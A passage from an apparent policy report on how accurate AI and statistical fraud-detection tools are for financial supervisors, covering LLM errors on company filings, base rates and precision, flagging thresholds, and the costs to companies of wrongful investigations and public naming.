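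Guan and colleagues used a language model to sort 190 wrong answers, including this one, by cause. Missing, wrong or unsupported evidence accounted for 76% of them, and a wrong definition or method for another 17%. Only two answers, about 1%, were wrong because of an arithmetic or sign error, so repeating the agent's calculation would catch very few errors. Nobody checked the model's labels, so the exact shares are uncertain.

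Recent models still attach correct numbers to the wrong entity, unit or period. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White et al., 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on questions about US company filings. GPT-6 Astra reported that the investment group Point72 held 256 shares in Take-Two Interactive at the end of 2022. A filing lists 256 shares for one firm in the group, but the whole group held 2,854,645. Claude read a column in dollars as thousands and reported $542 as $0.54 million. DeepSeek gave a Microsoft debt figure from a first-quarter report as the year-end figure.

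Such errors affected 0.7% to 5.4% of the figures that Zhu and colleagues could score on ordinary financial statements, and 17% to 34% on reports of shareholdings. When a question concerned the combined holding of a group, fewer than half of the figures referred to the right thing, though this result rests on only nine groups. A supervisor looking for hidden links between investors would ask this type of question. Units can also cause errors in these reports. US investment managers stated the value of their holdings in thousands of dollars until January 2023 and in whole dollars afterwards, so comparing values across that date without converting them shows a false thousandfold rise.

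The software can also produce a false lead when it fails to retrieve a relevant document. In a separate test of the search step, Zhu and colleagues found that six searches, each returning five passages, gathered all the necessary evidence for only 57% of questions. If a missing passage contains the company's explanation, the model may report that the company gave none.

Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, found that a language model can wrongly report a figure as undisclosed even when it has the right documents. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, wrote in a memo that Home Depot had "not disclosed" its comparable sales growth, although the earnings release gave it as 0.8%. Codex made 132 such false statements in 360 memos, while two of the three other systems made none. This kind of error leaves a gap in an investment memo, but it could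 lead a supervisor to wrongly suspect a company of breaching disclosure rules.

Luo and colleagues had the four systems write 1,440 memos on 30 large companies, and checked 77,272 claims against official documents. The documents contradicted only 1.2% to 1.8% of the claims, but a memo contained around 50 to 60 claims, and 37% to 41% of memos had at least one that was contradicted. Many of Codex's errors fell in the same memos, so 37% of its memos contained an error. If the errors had fallen at random, about two thirds would have (1 − (1 − 0.0177)^63). People reviewed 200 of the contradictions and confirmed 94% of them. The paper leaves the equivalent figures blank for claims that the software marked as correct, so the true error rate could be higher.

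A model can also report contradictions in accounts that have none. *FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) took financial statements from 43 large US companies and planted errors in some copies. The models were given a checklist of relationships that should hold between the figures. In nine of the 14 complete tests, the model called between 95% and 100% of the clean statements inconsistent. Panda traces part of the problem to the checklist, which encouraged models to assume that the figures they saw were complete. If a statement leaves out a small item, the remaining items will not add up to the total, even though nothing is wrong. One model flagged none of the clean statements and found every planted error. When the figures were rounded as in a real report, it still raised no false alarms but found only 79% of the errors.

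### FinGround and FinVerify

*FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes a system that checks what a language model has written about a company's filings, to catch errors before anyone acts on them. It sorts the claims into six types, such as amounts, dates and comparisons, and chooses a method for checking each type. To check a revenue figure, the system finds the matching table cell and compares the value, unit, period and company. For a calculated figure such as a profit margin, it selects one of 47 formulas, fetches the inputs and recalculates the figure, allowing a difference of 0.5% for rounding. It then rewrites any claim that lacks support and adds a reference to the page or table cell. For high-stakes work, users can have it remove unsupported claims instead.

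FinGround found 90.2% of the unsupported or contradicted claims in 1,200 answers whose claims three financial experts had labelled, with a precision of 92.7%. To show that better searching did not fully explain this result, Guo and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same retrieved documents. On one benchmark, 11.3% of GPT-4o's claims were unsupported or contradicted, compared with 3.6% for FinGround. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its 11.3% rate is a poor guide to how current models would perform.

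FinGround is weakest when the wrong value is close to the right one. It detected only 71.4% of errors that were within 5% of the correct value. A stricter setting detected 89% of them but raised the false positive rate by 8.3 percentage points.

Its false alarms are a concern for honest companies. About half involved cautious wording such as "may" or "approximately", which is common in the risk sections of annual reports. Another 31% involved restated figures. A company that openly corrects last year's profit has two published figures for the same year, and a tool that compares them without context will wrongly flag them as a contradiction.

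In a four-week trial, 24 financial analysts noticed 27 errors that FinGround had missed, more than half of them in calculated figures. They may have overlooked others. The analysts strongly preferred references to an exact table cell, which let them check a claim in seconds instead of minutes.

Guan and colleagues' tool, FinVerify, applies a stricter standard of proof. A language model first lists the figures behind an answer, giving a word-for-word quotation, period, unit and company for each. Ordinary code then searches the source for the quotation and discards it if the words are missing or do not contain the number. This stops invented quotations, but a real quotation with the wrong period attached can still pass.

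Fixed rules then run up to five checks on the answer: whether the documents were public at the relevant time, whether the sources contain the figures, whether the figures are comparable, whether the arithmetic is right, and whether the formula suits the question. FinVerify accepts an answer only if it passes every check that applies, and rejects it only if a check proves an error. Otherwise it abstains and leaves the question to a person.

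For US companies, many checks rely on XBRL, a format in which companies tag each figure in their accounts with its meaning, period and unit. *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) used these tags to recalculate answers, and accepted no answer known to be wrong in any of its 18 tests.

The tags helped catch an error in a language model's answer about Texas Instruments. The model gave the company's current assets for 2025 as $8,946 million. It had correctly added four real figures but left out $4,804 million of inventory, which the company's own tags include as a fifth part of the total. The correct answer was $13,750 million. Without the check against the tags, the company would appear to have overstated its current assets by more than half.

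Guan and colleagues mainly report how often the accepted answers were right. Rejections matter more to a company under suspicion, because a rejected statement leads to questions. The table uses their counts to show how many rejected answers were correct, and compares the results with those of a language model that simply accepts or rejects each answer.

| Test | Rejected by FinVerify | Of these, correct | Rejected by the language model | Of these, correct |
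|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers from AI agents | 200 | 65 (33%) | 81 | 12 (15%) |
| Totals recalculated from US filings (XBRLFiling) | 111 | 17 (15%) | 339 | 247 (73%) |
| Questions on passages from filings (FinanceBench) | 17 | 6 (35%) | 34 | 22 (65%) |
| Text and table only (FinQA) | 71 | 46 (65%) | 400 | 333 (83%) |
| Text and table only (TAT-QA) | 17 | 13 (76%) | 377 | 338 (90%) |

FinVerify did best on totals recalculated from tagged filings, where it also accepted only one wrong answer out of 485. When it had only a passage and a table, most of its rejections were mistakes. Most answers in those two tests were correct, which makes a high share of mistaken rejections more likely. On the long answers, FinVerify rejected more than five times as many correct answers as the plain language model did, but it accepted 21 wrong ones, compared with the model's 120.

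The comparison somewhat favors FinVerify, because the language model had less evidence in three of the five tests. Both systems used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger model might do better. Guan and colleagues also designed the five checks around errors from the same long answers they later used as a test.

Even a perfect match with a company's tags shows only that a statement agrees with what the company filed. If Fennick recorded mower sales too early, its tagged sales figure is wrong, and a press release that repeats the figure will still match it. Fennick's claim that AI inspects every mower has no tagged figure to compare it with. The software can confirm that Fennick made the claim and collect public evidence about it, but an official would still have to ask Fennick for its inspection records.

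## Why many flags are wrong even when a tool is accurate

The chance that a flag on Fennick is right depends on the tool's recall, its false positive rate and the share of companies in the population that have broken the rules. When very few have, a tool that wrongly flags even a small share of the honest companies can produce more false flags than correct ones.

### How rare cases lower precision

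Precision follows from three numbers:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Suppose a supervisor runs a tool with 87% recall and a 5% false positive rate on 5,000 companies. The table shows the average result at three base rates.

| Base rate | Real cases flagged | Honest companies flagged | All flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 43.5 of 50 | 247.5 of 4,950 | 291 | 15% |
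| 10% | 435 of 500 | 225 of 4,500 | 660 | 66% |
| 50% | 2,175 of 2,500 | 125 of 2,500 | 2,300 | 95% |

Zavitsanos, Mavroeidis and colleagues (2021), in *Financial misstatement detection*, found that much of the earlier work tested models on equal numbers of honest and misstated accounts, sometimes only 38 of each. That 50% base rate is unrealistic for fraud. The same model could reach a precision of 95% in such a test and 15% in use, where fraud is much rarer.

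Zavitsanos and Paliouras (2026), in *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data*, ran a more realistic test on US annual reports, about 1% of which contained a misstatement. They let each model flag only as many reports as contained misstatements. Of the best model's flags, 20% were correct, compared with less than 6% for the method of Bao and colleagues. The best model wrongly flagged fewer than one in 100 honest reports, but there were so many honest reports that four out of five of its flags were wrong.

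### CMID at a lower base rate

Wen and Guo did not publish a false positive rate for CMID, their tool for finding exaggerated AI claims. Rearranging the formula gives one:

false positive rate = recall × base rate × (1 − precision) ÷ (precision × (1 − base rate))

Wen and Guo report a precision of 0.891, a recall of 0.874 and a base rate of 12.4%, which gives a false positive rate of about 1.5%. If recall and the false positive rate stayed the same, precision would be about 75% at a base rate of 5%, and 37% at a base rate of 1%. The false positive rate and the two lower precision figures were calculated for this report and do not appear in Wen and Guo's paper.

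These figures are probably optimistic. The 12.4% rate covers the whole dataset, and Wen and Guo do not give the rate for the two test years. If it was 20% in those years, the false positive rate would be 2.7%, and precision at a base rate of 1% would fall to 25%. The tool may also do worse in other markets. On US filings, its F1 score fell from 0.882 to 0.798.

### Where to set the threshold

A lower threshold catches more frauds but also flags more honest companies, so the best choice depends on what each kind of mistake costs.

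Suppose a missed fraud causes $10 million in losses that an inquiry would have prevented, and a wrongful inquiry costs the company and the supervisor a combined $500,000. The table compares three thresholds for 5,000 companies, 50 of them fraudulent.

| Threshold | Frauds caught | Honest companies flagged | Cost of missed frauds | Cost of wrongful inquiries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 48 | 990 | $20m | $495m | $515m |
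| Middle | 44 | 248 | $60m | $124m | $184m |
| High | 30 | 50 | $200m | $25m | $225m |

The middle threshold is cheapest. If a wrongful inquiry cost $1 million, the high threshold would be cheapest, at $250 million against $308 million.

By the same reasoning, an inquiry into a single company is worth opening if the probability of fraud is higher than the cost of a wrongful inquiry divided by the sum of the two costs. Here that threshold is 0.5 ÷ 10.5, or about 4.8%. To use the rule, a supervisor would first have to turn a tool's score into a probability by checking how often past flags with similar scores were right. CMID's score of 87.3 for the factory with 12 production lines, for example, does not mean an 87.3% chance of exaggeration.

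The threshold can also differ by stage. A low probability can justify having an analyst spend half an hour on Fennick's public filings, because that places no burden on Fennick. A letter demanding every distributor contract needs a higher probability.

Beneish set the M-score's cut-off in a similar way, but used an investor's costs. According to the CFA Institute, he reasoned that a manipulator's shares lose about 40% in the quarter of discovery, while an honest company's shares gain about 2%. Missing a manipulator therefore costs an investor at least 20 times as much as avoiding an honest company. A supervisor has no reason to adopt the same cut-off, because investigating Fennick by mistake imposes real costs, while an investor who avoids it by mistake only gives up a small gain. In a test on companies Beneish had kept out of training, the model missed half of the manipulators and flagged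 7.2% of the innocent companies. If 1% of companies were manipulators, about 7% of the flags would be right.

No cut-off on a weak score catches every important case without many false flags. Beneish (2023), in *Perspectives on Fraud Prediction Research*, lists two notable misses. WorldCom, the US telecoms company, scored −2.654 in 2001. A cut-off low enough to flag it would also flag a company where nothing had changed from the year before, which scores −2.48. Carillion, a British construction company, scored −2.113 in 2016. A cut-off of −2.2 would catch it, but that cut-off flagged a third of Greek companies.

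*The Cost of Fraud Prediction Errors* (Beneish and Vorst, 2021) compared the costs and benefits of seven models. Even the best model produced more than 100 false positives for each real case, and all seven were too expensive for auditors. In an example from the Kelley School of Business, where Beneish teaches, 60 of 10,000 companies are fraudulent. The newer models would catch 42 of the 60 and wrongly flag 3,976 honest companies.

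Whether a model pays off for auditors depends heavily on whether the calculation uses means or medians. Beneish puts an auditor's mean benefit from catching a fraud at $156 million and the mean cost of a wrong flag at $1.2 million, so a model breaks even at 130 wrong flags for each right one. The school's example has 95, which would pay off. Beneish's own total has 251, which would not, but it compares 217 fraudulent companies with 54,400 observations of honest ones, which can count the same company once for every year. With the median figures of $6.5 million and $0.3 million, a model breaks even at about 22 wrong flags for each right one, and both examples lose money. The results differ because a few enormous frauds raise the mean benefit.

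Beneish and Vorst estimate that several of the models were worthwhile for regulators, partly because regulators have limited staff and can investigate only some of the companies flagged. Taylor makes a case against too much caution in *How Test Power Impacts Research Relevance*, arguing that accounting researchers typically give far more weight to false alarms than to missed cases, which makes their work less useful to others.

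### How much fraud nobody finds

All of these calculations need a base rate, and nobody knows the true one, because some frauds never come to light.

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen to estimate how many companies commit fraud. Andersen was one of the five largest audit firms until it collapsed after the scandal at its client Enron, an energy company. Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to check their accounts thoroughly. Journalists and short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, were also looking for similar fraud at these companies.

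Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large US companies. They counted only misconduct that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. They assumed that both groups had cheated equally often, and that extra scrutiny of the former Andersen clients had exposed all their fraud. Under these assumptions, the share of fraud that normally comes to light is the discovery rate at the other companies divided by the rate at the former Andersen clients.

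That share was 29% for fraud that auditors exposed, 34% for restatements (corrections of published accounts), 47% for securities lawsuits and 52% for SEC enforcement releases. Dyck and colleagues' best estimate is 33% (95% confidence interval 24% to 45%), which combines the first two because new auditors were most likely to find those. In an average year, 3.4% of large companies were committing securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing 3.4% by 33% gives a true rate of about 10% (interval 7% to 14%).

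The evidence supports the first assumption fairly well. Before the scandal, Andersen's clients were not significantly more likely to cheat, by any of eight measures. Between 2004 and 2006, when the extra attention had faded, the two groups again had similar discovery rates. The second assumption is probably too strong, but any fraud that stayed hidden at the former Andersen clients would put the true rate above 10%.

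The estimate of hidden fraud could also be too high, because suspicion of anything connected with Andersen may have led to lawsuits and restatements over minor problems. The study counts alleged fraud, since the cases settled before any court ruled on intent. The figures are also two decades old and cover only large US companies, so 10% is only a rough guide to other markets.

Some apparent false positives may be frauds that have not been discovered. Suppose the 50 known frauds among the 5,000 companies are only a third of the total, and another 100 are hidden. If the tool detects hidden frauds at the same rate as known ones, 87 of its 248 apparent false positives are real cases, and its precision is 45% instead of 15%. If it cannot distinguish hidden frauds from honest companies, only about five of the 248 are real. Precision is then 17%, and recall across all 150 frauds is 32%, compared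 with 87% for the known ones. Even in the better case, more than half of the flagged companies are honest.

### What a model learns from past cases

A model trained on past enforcement is probably closer to the worse case, because the frauds that authorities catch are not a random sample. The SEC has a limited budget and selects cases with strong evidence, according to Dechow (2011). Many of the companies had already restated their earnings, the press or analysts had raised doubts about others, and insiders often reported problems directly. The resulting list is reliable but incomplete. *AuditFraudBench* narrows it further by keeping only cases with a detailed account of the manipulation and giving priority to those with a large financial impact.

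The base rate also depends on which list of misstatements is used. Zavitsanos and colleagues labelled the same 2,942 annual reports for 2008 from two sources. Seventeen were misstated according to the SEC's releases, and 67 according to a commercial database of restatements. For 1998, the SEC's releases gave the higher count, with 27 against the database's 11. On the 2008 reports, a tool with a recall of 87% and a false positive rate of 5% would have a precision of 9% using the SEC's labels and 29% using the database's.

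Misstatements take two to three years on average to come to light, so the data used to train a model today labels many recent ones as honest. When Zavitsanos and colleagues relabelled their data to reflect this delay, about 40% of the misstatements in the training years became "honest", and the performance of models that read the text of annual reports dropped sharply. Before the change, a model that used only the company's name had done almost as well as one that used the text, so the text models had mostly learned which companies had misstated their accounts before. They could still have flagged a company because of its name after it had stopped misstating its accounts.

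Some newer methods treat companies without a confirmed fraud as unknown instead of honest. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* tests one such method on 14 general datasets, with labels for only a quarter of the real cases. On a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards precision and recall at every threshold, a standard model that treated every unlabelled example as a non-case scored 0.18. The new method scored 0.50, and the standard model with complete labels scored 0.65. The gain on real company accounts was much smaller, with precision rising from 17.6% to 19.1% when both methods used the same underlying network.

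These methods depend on an assumption about how likely frauds are to escape notice. *Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes and Multilayer Networks* (2026) assumes that every fraud has the same chance of escaping. Dechow's description of how the SEC picks its cases makes that doubtful for company accounts. *Corporate Fraud Detection in Rich-yet-Noisy Financial Graph* (2025) instead lets the chance depend on the company and the companies connected to it.

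Enforcement priorities can also reinforce themselves. If officials concentrate on one industry for a few years, they will find more cases there. A model trained on those cases will flag more companies in that industry, officials will look there again, and the next model will be trained on even more cases from it. China's securities regulator made AI claims a priority for 2024 and 2025, so models trained on its cases from those years could have this problem.

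### Which honest companies get flagged more often

Young and fast-growing companies resemble companies that manipulate their accounts in several of the figures that tools use. Sales growth raises the M-score directly, and early-stage AI companies made up 41% of the false positives in Wen and Guo's error analysis. Wen and Guo do not say what share of the honest companies in the test were early-stage, so the false positive rate for these companies cannot be worked out from that figure. If the share was well below 41%, as seems likely, the tool wrongly flags honest early-stage companies more often than other honest companies.

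Growth can't simply be removed from the score, because it is sometimes a sign of real fraud. Wirecard, the German payments company that collapsed in 2020, increased its sales by 45% in 2017 and had an M-score of −1.161.

The evidence on small companies is harder to interpret. In Dyck and colleagues' data, smaller companies had higher M-scores than larger ones with similar profitability and debt, but larger companies were more likely to appear in SEC enforcement releases. The M-score may be wrongly flagging small companies, or the SEC may be overlooking small frauds. Both are probably partly true. Dyck and colleagues estimate that lawsuits expose only 29% of securities fraud at smaller companies, against 47% at large ones, because lawyers can earn less from suing a small company. Even the smaller companies in the M-score comparison had assets of more than $750 million, so that pattern may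 not extend to very small ones.

A company's type of business also affects its score. Andersen's clients had M-scores 0.14 lower on average than other companies of similar size, profitability and debt. Utilities made up about twice the usual share of Andersen's clients, and when Dyck and colleagues compared companies within the same industry and year, the gap shrank to 0.02. A company with an unusual business model may have no good comparison group. Tools that look for unusual accounts will tend to flag it every year, however carefully it keeps its books.

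### What a supervisor should measure and publish

A single accuracy figure can hide large differences between groups of companies. Suppose the 4,950 honest companies include 1,000 young ones, and the tool wrongly flags 15% of the young companies but only 2.5% of the others. The overall false positive rate is then about 5%. Supervisors should therefore publish the rate separately by age, size, growth and industry, along with the number of companies in each group, so readers can see which rates are based on few cases.

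The supervisor should also publish how many companies it searched, how many it flagged, and how many flags ended in a closed review, an inquiry or a finding. A company or a court could use these figures to estimate how often a flag leads to a finding. The figures should come from actual use at the supervisor's chosen threshold, since a vendor's test may have used a different base rate. The supervisor should keep closed cases separate from open ones and update the results for several years, because some frauds come to light only after a review has closed.

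To learn what the tool misses, the supervisor has to examine a random sample of unflagged companies. In the example with 291 flags, 4,709 companies are unflagged. If officials examined 200 of these thoroughly and found no fraud, they could be about 95% confident that the fraud rate among unflagged companies was below 1.5%. There could still be up to about 70 frauds among the 4,709, more than the 50 known cases. A larger sample would narrow the range, but more companies would have to answer questions without having done anything suspicious. Supervisors that already inspect some firms at random could use those results instead.

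Finally, the supervisor should state where its training labels came from, when they end, and what costs it assumed in setting the threshold. Publishing the exact threshold could help companies stay just below it. Wen and Guo withheld CMID's thresholds and weights for that reason, but published its error rates.

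## How a flag can become public, and what a wrong one costs a company

In the example with a 1% base rate, 85% of the flags were wrong. The cost of a wrong flag depends on how far the case proceeds before someone finds the mistake. Suppose Fennick's year-end sales were genuine, because a retail chain had ordered mowers early for a spring promotion and had no right to return them. If an analyst works this out from public filings, the flag costs Fennick nothing. If not, Fennick starts to incur costs long before anyone decides whether it did something wrong.

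### Costs that outsiders never see

*Undisclosed SEC Investigations* (Blackburne, Kepler and colleagues, 2019) reports that the SEC closed about 45% of its preliminary inquiries between 1992 and 2010 without opening a formal investigation. The investigations that went ahead at listed companies lasted slightly over three years on average.

The first large expense is responding to the demand for documents. Suppose the supervisor asks Fennick for two years of emails about distributors, and a search turns up 300,000. Reviewers who read 60 an hour need 5,000 hours, which at $80 an hour costs $400,000, not counting senior lawyers' advice. An honest company has to search as thoroughly as a dishonest one, though software can cut the hours.

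The cost of managers' time is harder to estimate. George Mason University's *Even if it goes nowhere, an SEC investigation will cost you* (2026) summarises a study of 4,754 SEC investigations of listed companies between 1983 and 2016. Companies under investigation spent 9.2% less on research and development and 4.5% less on buildings and equipment. Their chief executives were 39% more likely to leave, and their chief financial officers were five times as likely to leave. The SEC never penalised most of the companies it investigated, and Bret Johnson, one of the researchers, was surprised by how strong the changes were at those companies.

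If Fennick normally spends $10 million a year on research, a 9.2% cut lasting three years removes about $2.8 million. The true loss is the profit that research would have earned, which could be larger or smaller. The $500,000 assumed earlier for a wrongful inquiry may therefore be too low for one that lasts years. But the SEC doesn't pick companies at random, and some of the companies it picked would have cut spending and replaced managers anyway because business was bad. Johnson also leaves open whether the changes reflect cooperation or guilty companies correcting their misconduct.

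An investigation can also hold up the audit, because its findings might change the accounts. Fennick's auditor may want an outside law firm to examine the year-end sales before signing its opinion. Loan agreements often require audited accounts by a fixed date, so a delay can put an honest borrower in breach. Its bank could then charge more or demand early repayment.

### Why a closed case is not always a false positive

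In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, the SEC (2026) closed 1,095 matters in which it had investigated "potentially violative conduct". The law firm Cooley (2026) says the SEC had never published such a count before. That year the SEC also filed 456 enforcement actions, of which 303 were new cases that did not follow from an earlier court ruling or order. If each of the 303 came from one matter, about 22% of the matters resolved that year (303 of 1,398) led to a case. Johnson estimates that 20% of investigations end in a penalty.

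The other 78% can't serve as a false positive count, because the SEC may drop a matter for reasons other than the company's innocence. Staff may close it because the evidence is too thin to win in court, even though they still believe that somebody broke the rules. Priorities also changed in 2025, when new leadership shifted the SEC's focus from record-keeping cases to fraud. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Impact of SEC Case Backlog on Investigations* (2021) reports that a one-standard-deviation rise in how busy an SEC office was cut the likelihood of enforcement by 19.4%.

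The 1,095 matters are also not all investigations of companies. Of the 12,861 investigations that Blackburne and colleagues obtained, only 3,948 fitted their sample of listed companies, which left out cases about securities trading. Most of the rest concerned individuals, brokers and other targets without listed shares. The SEC also does not report how many of the 1,095 began with a flag from software and how many with a complaint or a press report. The figure does show that a company under investigation has a good chance of never being charged, so what happens to it in the meantime matters.

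### When the news gets out

Formal SEC investigations are non-public under the agency's rules, according to a legal handbook from PLI. American companies also have no general duty to disclose them. In 2016 a federal court in New York ruled that the film company Lions Gate did not have to tell investors about an SEC investigation or the agency's notice that it might bring charges.

Most companies don't disclose an SEC investigation at first. Blackburne and colleagues used freedom-of-information requests to get a list of every formal investigation that the SEC closed between January 2000 and August 2017. Only 19% of the investigations of listed companies were public within ten trading days of opening, and 44% were public by the time they closed. The median company's shares moved in line with the market on the day the investigation opened, but trailed it by 5.7% after 250 trading days and by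 9.4% after 500.

This slow decline does not show how much an investigation alone harms a company. The SEC refused to release the outcomes, so the sample mixes guilty and innocent companies. Some of the shares probably fell because misconduct came to light, or because the business was already weak, which had attracted the SEC's attention. Since most investors did not know about the investigations, publicity can explain only part of the fall.

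The closest evidence on companies that were never charged comes from *Is “Not Guilty” the Same as “Innocent”?* (Solomon and Soltes, 2021), which used confidential records of all the SEC's financial fraud investigations that began between 2002 and 2005, whatever the outcome. Among the uncharged companies, those that disclosed the investigation did 11.7% worse over the next year than those that did not. Across the study, companies that disclosed also faced more shareholder lawsuits, and chief executives who disclosed were 13.8 percentage points more likely to have left by the end of the following year, according to Benefits Canada.

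Neither group in the 11.7% comparison was charged, so penalties can't explain the gap. Other bad news might explain it, because companies choose whether to disclose, and one that expects a restatement or a leak has more reason to do so. Some of the uncharged companies may also have broken the rules. The 11.7% figure therefore probably overstates what publicity costs an innocent company, but it is still the best available sign that investors punish companies before any wrongdoing is proved.

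A company that stays silent risks a leak. In November 2019, the *Wall Street Journal* revealed that the SEC had been investigating the accounting of Under Armour, a sportswear maker, for more than two years. The shares fell 19% that day, according to Penn Today's *How undisclosed SEC investigations lead to insider trading*. In 2021, Under Armour paid $9 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors by not disclosing that it was pulling orders forward from later quarters to meet sales forecasts. But investors in 2019 could not have known how the case would end, and they might have sold Fennick's shares after a similar story.

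Announcements by authorities do not always have such an effect. Grant Thornton's *Increased transparency in enforcement* covers 26 cases between 2020 and 2024 in which the UK's competition authority named listed companies it was investigating. Their shares fell by an average of 0.8% within a day. The estimate is preliminary and the sample is small. A competition inquiry also gives investors no reason to doubt a company's reported profit, so suspicion of false accounts would probably lower the share price more.

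A trading suspension is harsher, because shareholders cannot sell at any price while it lasts. The SEC can suspend trading in a share for up to ten business days without first proving a violation. In fiscal 2026, it ordered 13 suspensions over suspected manipulation of shares in companies based in Asia (SEC, 2026). A suspended company may have done nothing wrong, since outsiders can manipulate its share price without its help. If Fennick's shares were suspended in a month when it planned to sell new ones, it would have to raise the money elsewhere.

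### What a published charge does to a guilty company

*The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) reports the largest and most frequently quoted losses. It covers all 585 companies that US authorities targeted for false accounts or poor financial controls from 1978 to 2002. The sample excludes cases that the SEC dropped, so the results describe only companies that faced action. The table shows how far the shares fell, relative to the market, on the day of each kind of news.

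| News | Events with price data | Average fall | Median fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company reveals an accounting irregularity | 179 | 25.5% | 20.3% |
| Auditor leaves | 23 | 34.2% | 17.2% |
| Company announces an inquiry or investigation | 230 | 14.4% | 9.7% |
| Authorities first publish their action | 256 | 9.6% | 3.4% |
| Shareholders file a class action | 167 | 8.9% | 5.3% |

The averages are well above the medians because a few companies collapsed. Much of the damage usually came before the authorities published a charge. The fall on the announcement of an investigation would be too high a figure to apply to Fennick, because these companies all went on to face enforcement. Many had also already revealed an irregularity or lost their auditor, so investors had good reason to expect the worst.

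The companies lost an average of 38% of their market value over all the event days combined. Karpoff and colleagues divided this loss into parts. For every dollar by which a company had inflated its value, it lost that dollar and another $3.08. Fines and lawsuits account for $0.36 of the extra loss. The other $2.71, more than 7.5 times the legal penalties, is what they call lost reputation, meaning that investors expected customers to buy less and lenders and suppliers to demand worse terms.

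Lost reputation is calculated as what remains after subtracting the other two parts, so it includes any error in them. An innocent company has no inflated value to lose, and customers have no lasting reason to avoid it once they know that it was honest. But they may never find out, because a charge makes headlines, while a closed investigation often ends with a private letter. A small company that needs a new loan in the meantime may not survive long enough to recover. About a third of the companies in the study went bankrupt while Karpoff and colleagues were tracking them, but many were probably failing already. There is no comparable figure for companies that authorities cleared.

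A fall in the share price also hurts some people more than others. If Fennick's shares drop 10% and recover within six months, a shareholder who holds on loses nothing, while one who sells at the bottom loses money to the buyer. Fennick is worse off mainly if it has to raise money, or if a bank or customer reacts to the price. An accused company's financing therefore matters at least as much as the size of the fall.

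### The dispute over naming companies early

Since 2001, the FCA had announced investigations only in exceptional circumstances. In February 2024 it proposed to announce more of them, and to name the companies involved, wherever it judged that this served the public interest. Companies would have had 24 hours' notice of an announcement, according to *FCA reveals 'exceptional circumstances' for announcing investigations into firms* (Jones, 2025).

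The FCA argued that an early announcement could warn customers before they lost more money and encourage witnesses to come forward. It also said other firms would learn which conduct was likely to get them into trouble and could correct their own. The idea had support in Parliament, where the Public Accounts Committee had called for more openness in 2022 after looking into the British Steel pension scheme.

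Most of the financial industry objected. The FCA's *Our Enforcement Guide and greater transparency of our enforcement investigations* (2025) records respondents' argument that the public would take an announcement as a sign of guilt, even if it included a reassuring statement. They pointed out that about 65% of the FCA's cases had ended without action. A young company could lose its customers and backers and close before the FCA cleared it. Of the 133 responses to the first consultation, 104 came from firms, trade bodies and professional advisers, who had an interest in the outcome. Consumer groups and whistleblowers' advocates wanted more publicity.

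A House of Lords committee sided with the industry. UK Parliament's *Lords report concludes that naming and shaming is not the way* (2025) reports that 56% of cases ended without further action, after investigations that took three to four years on average. The committee concluded from this record that about half of the firms investigated could suffer unfair damage. That conclusion assumes that every firm whose case closed without action was innocent, which is as unsafe an assumption for UK cases as for US ones.

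The FCA replied that share prices often did not react to its announcements, and that when they did, it was usually because the news included a likely cost, such as a large bill for compensating customers. It also said that investigations had become faster, and that none of those into regulated firms opened since April 2023 had closed without action. This last figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because these investigations were at most 26 months old by June 2025, while the average investigation in 2023/24 had taken 42 months. Clear cases tend to finish early, so the doubtful ones may still be open.

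In November 2024 the FCA proposed a softer version. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the FCA would consider the effect on the company in every case, allow it at least ten business days to respond, and make no announcement before the three-month point. Opposition remained strong, and the FCA dropped the public-interest test in March 2025.

The policy that took effect on 3 June 2025 keeps the exceptional-circumstances test for regulated and listed firms. One such circumstance is a need to maintain market confidence, according to Linklaters' *The FCA's new Enforcement Guide has landed*. The policy adds three situations in which the FCA may speak:

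- It can name those it suspects of offering financial services without permission, or of crimes linked to unregulated activity, to warn the public or help the investigation.
- It can confirm an investigation that the company, an affiliate or a public body has already made public.
- It can describe an investigation without naming the company, to educate the public or encourage firms to follow the rules.

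As a listed company, Fennick would normally stay unnamed unless it announced the investigation itself. Many companies do, partly because UK rules can require them to tell the market. Under the old policy, 22 of the FCA's 40 open investigations into regulated, listed or publicly traded firms were already public on 1 June 2025. The companies had disclosed 14 of these, the FCA had disclosed six, and two had become public through the FCA's statutory procedures.

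Leaving out the name doesn't always protect companies either. Some respondents cited 2014, when news of an FCA review of life insurance unsettled insurers' shares generally. Investors who can't tell which company is under suspicion may sell shares in several.

The rule for deciding when to open an inquiry also helps to explain why the two sides could not agree. Suppose that naming a guilty company early saves investors and customers £100 million, and that naming an innocent one costs £20 million. Naming is then worthwhile on average if the chance of guilt is above 20 ÷ 120, or 17%. If 35% to 44% of investigations end in action, and all of those companies are guilty, the average investigation is above that threshold. If naming an innocent company costs £100 million, the threshold rises to 50% and the average investigation falls below it. Nobody has a reliable estimate of either cost. The calculation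 also leaves out fairness, because the innocent company bears a loss so that others can benefit, and may get no compensation.

Under either assumption, a raw flag with a precision of 15% should stay private. The case for naming is strongest for unregulated firms, which made up over 60% of the FCA's investigations into firms. The FCA has few other ways to stop these firms while it investigates, and the new policy gives it the most freedom to name them. The FCA has also promised to report each year how many cases it publicised and then closed without action. That count will include some guilty companies, but it will be better evidence for future disputes than either side had in 2024.

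### Wirecard and the cost of staying silent

Wirecard is a strong argument against too much caution. The *Financial Times* raised doubts about the German payments company's accounts from 2015, and in early 2019 it reported suspected forgery at the Singapore office. BaFin, the German financial supervisor, responded by banning bets against Wirecard's shares for two months and filing a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists. Many investors saw this as official support for the company.

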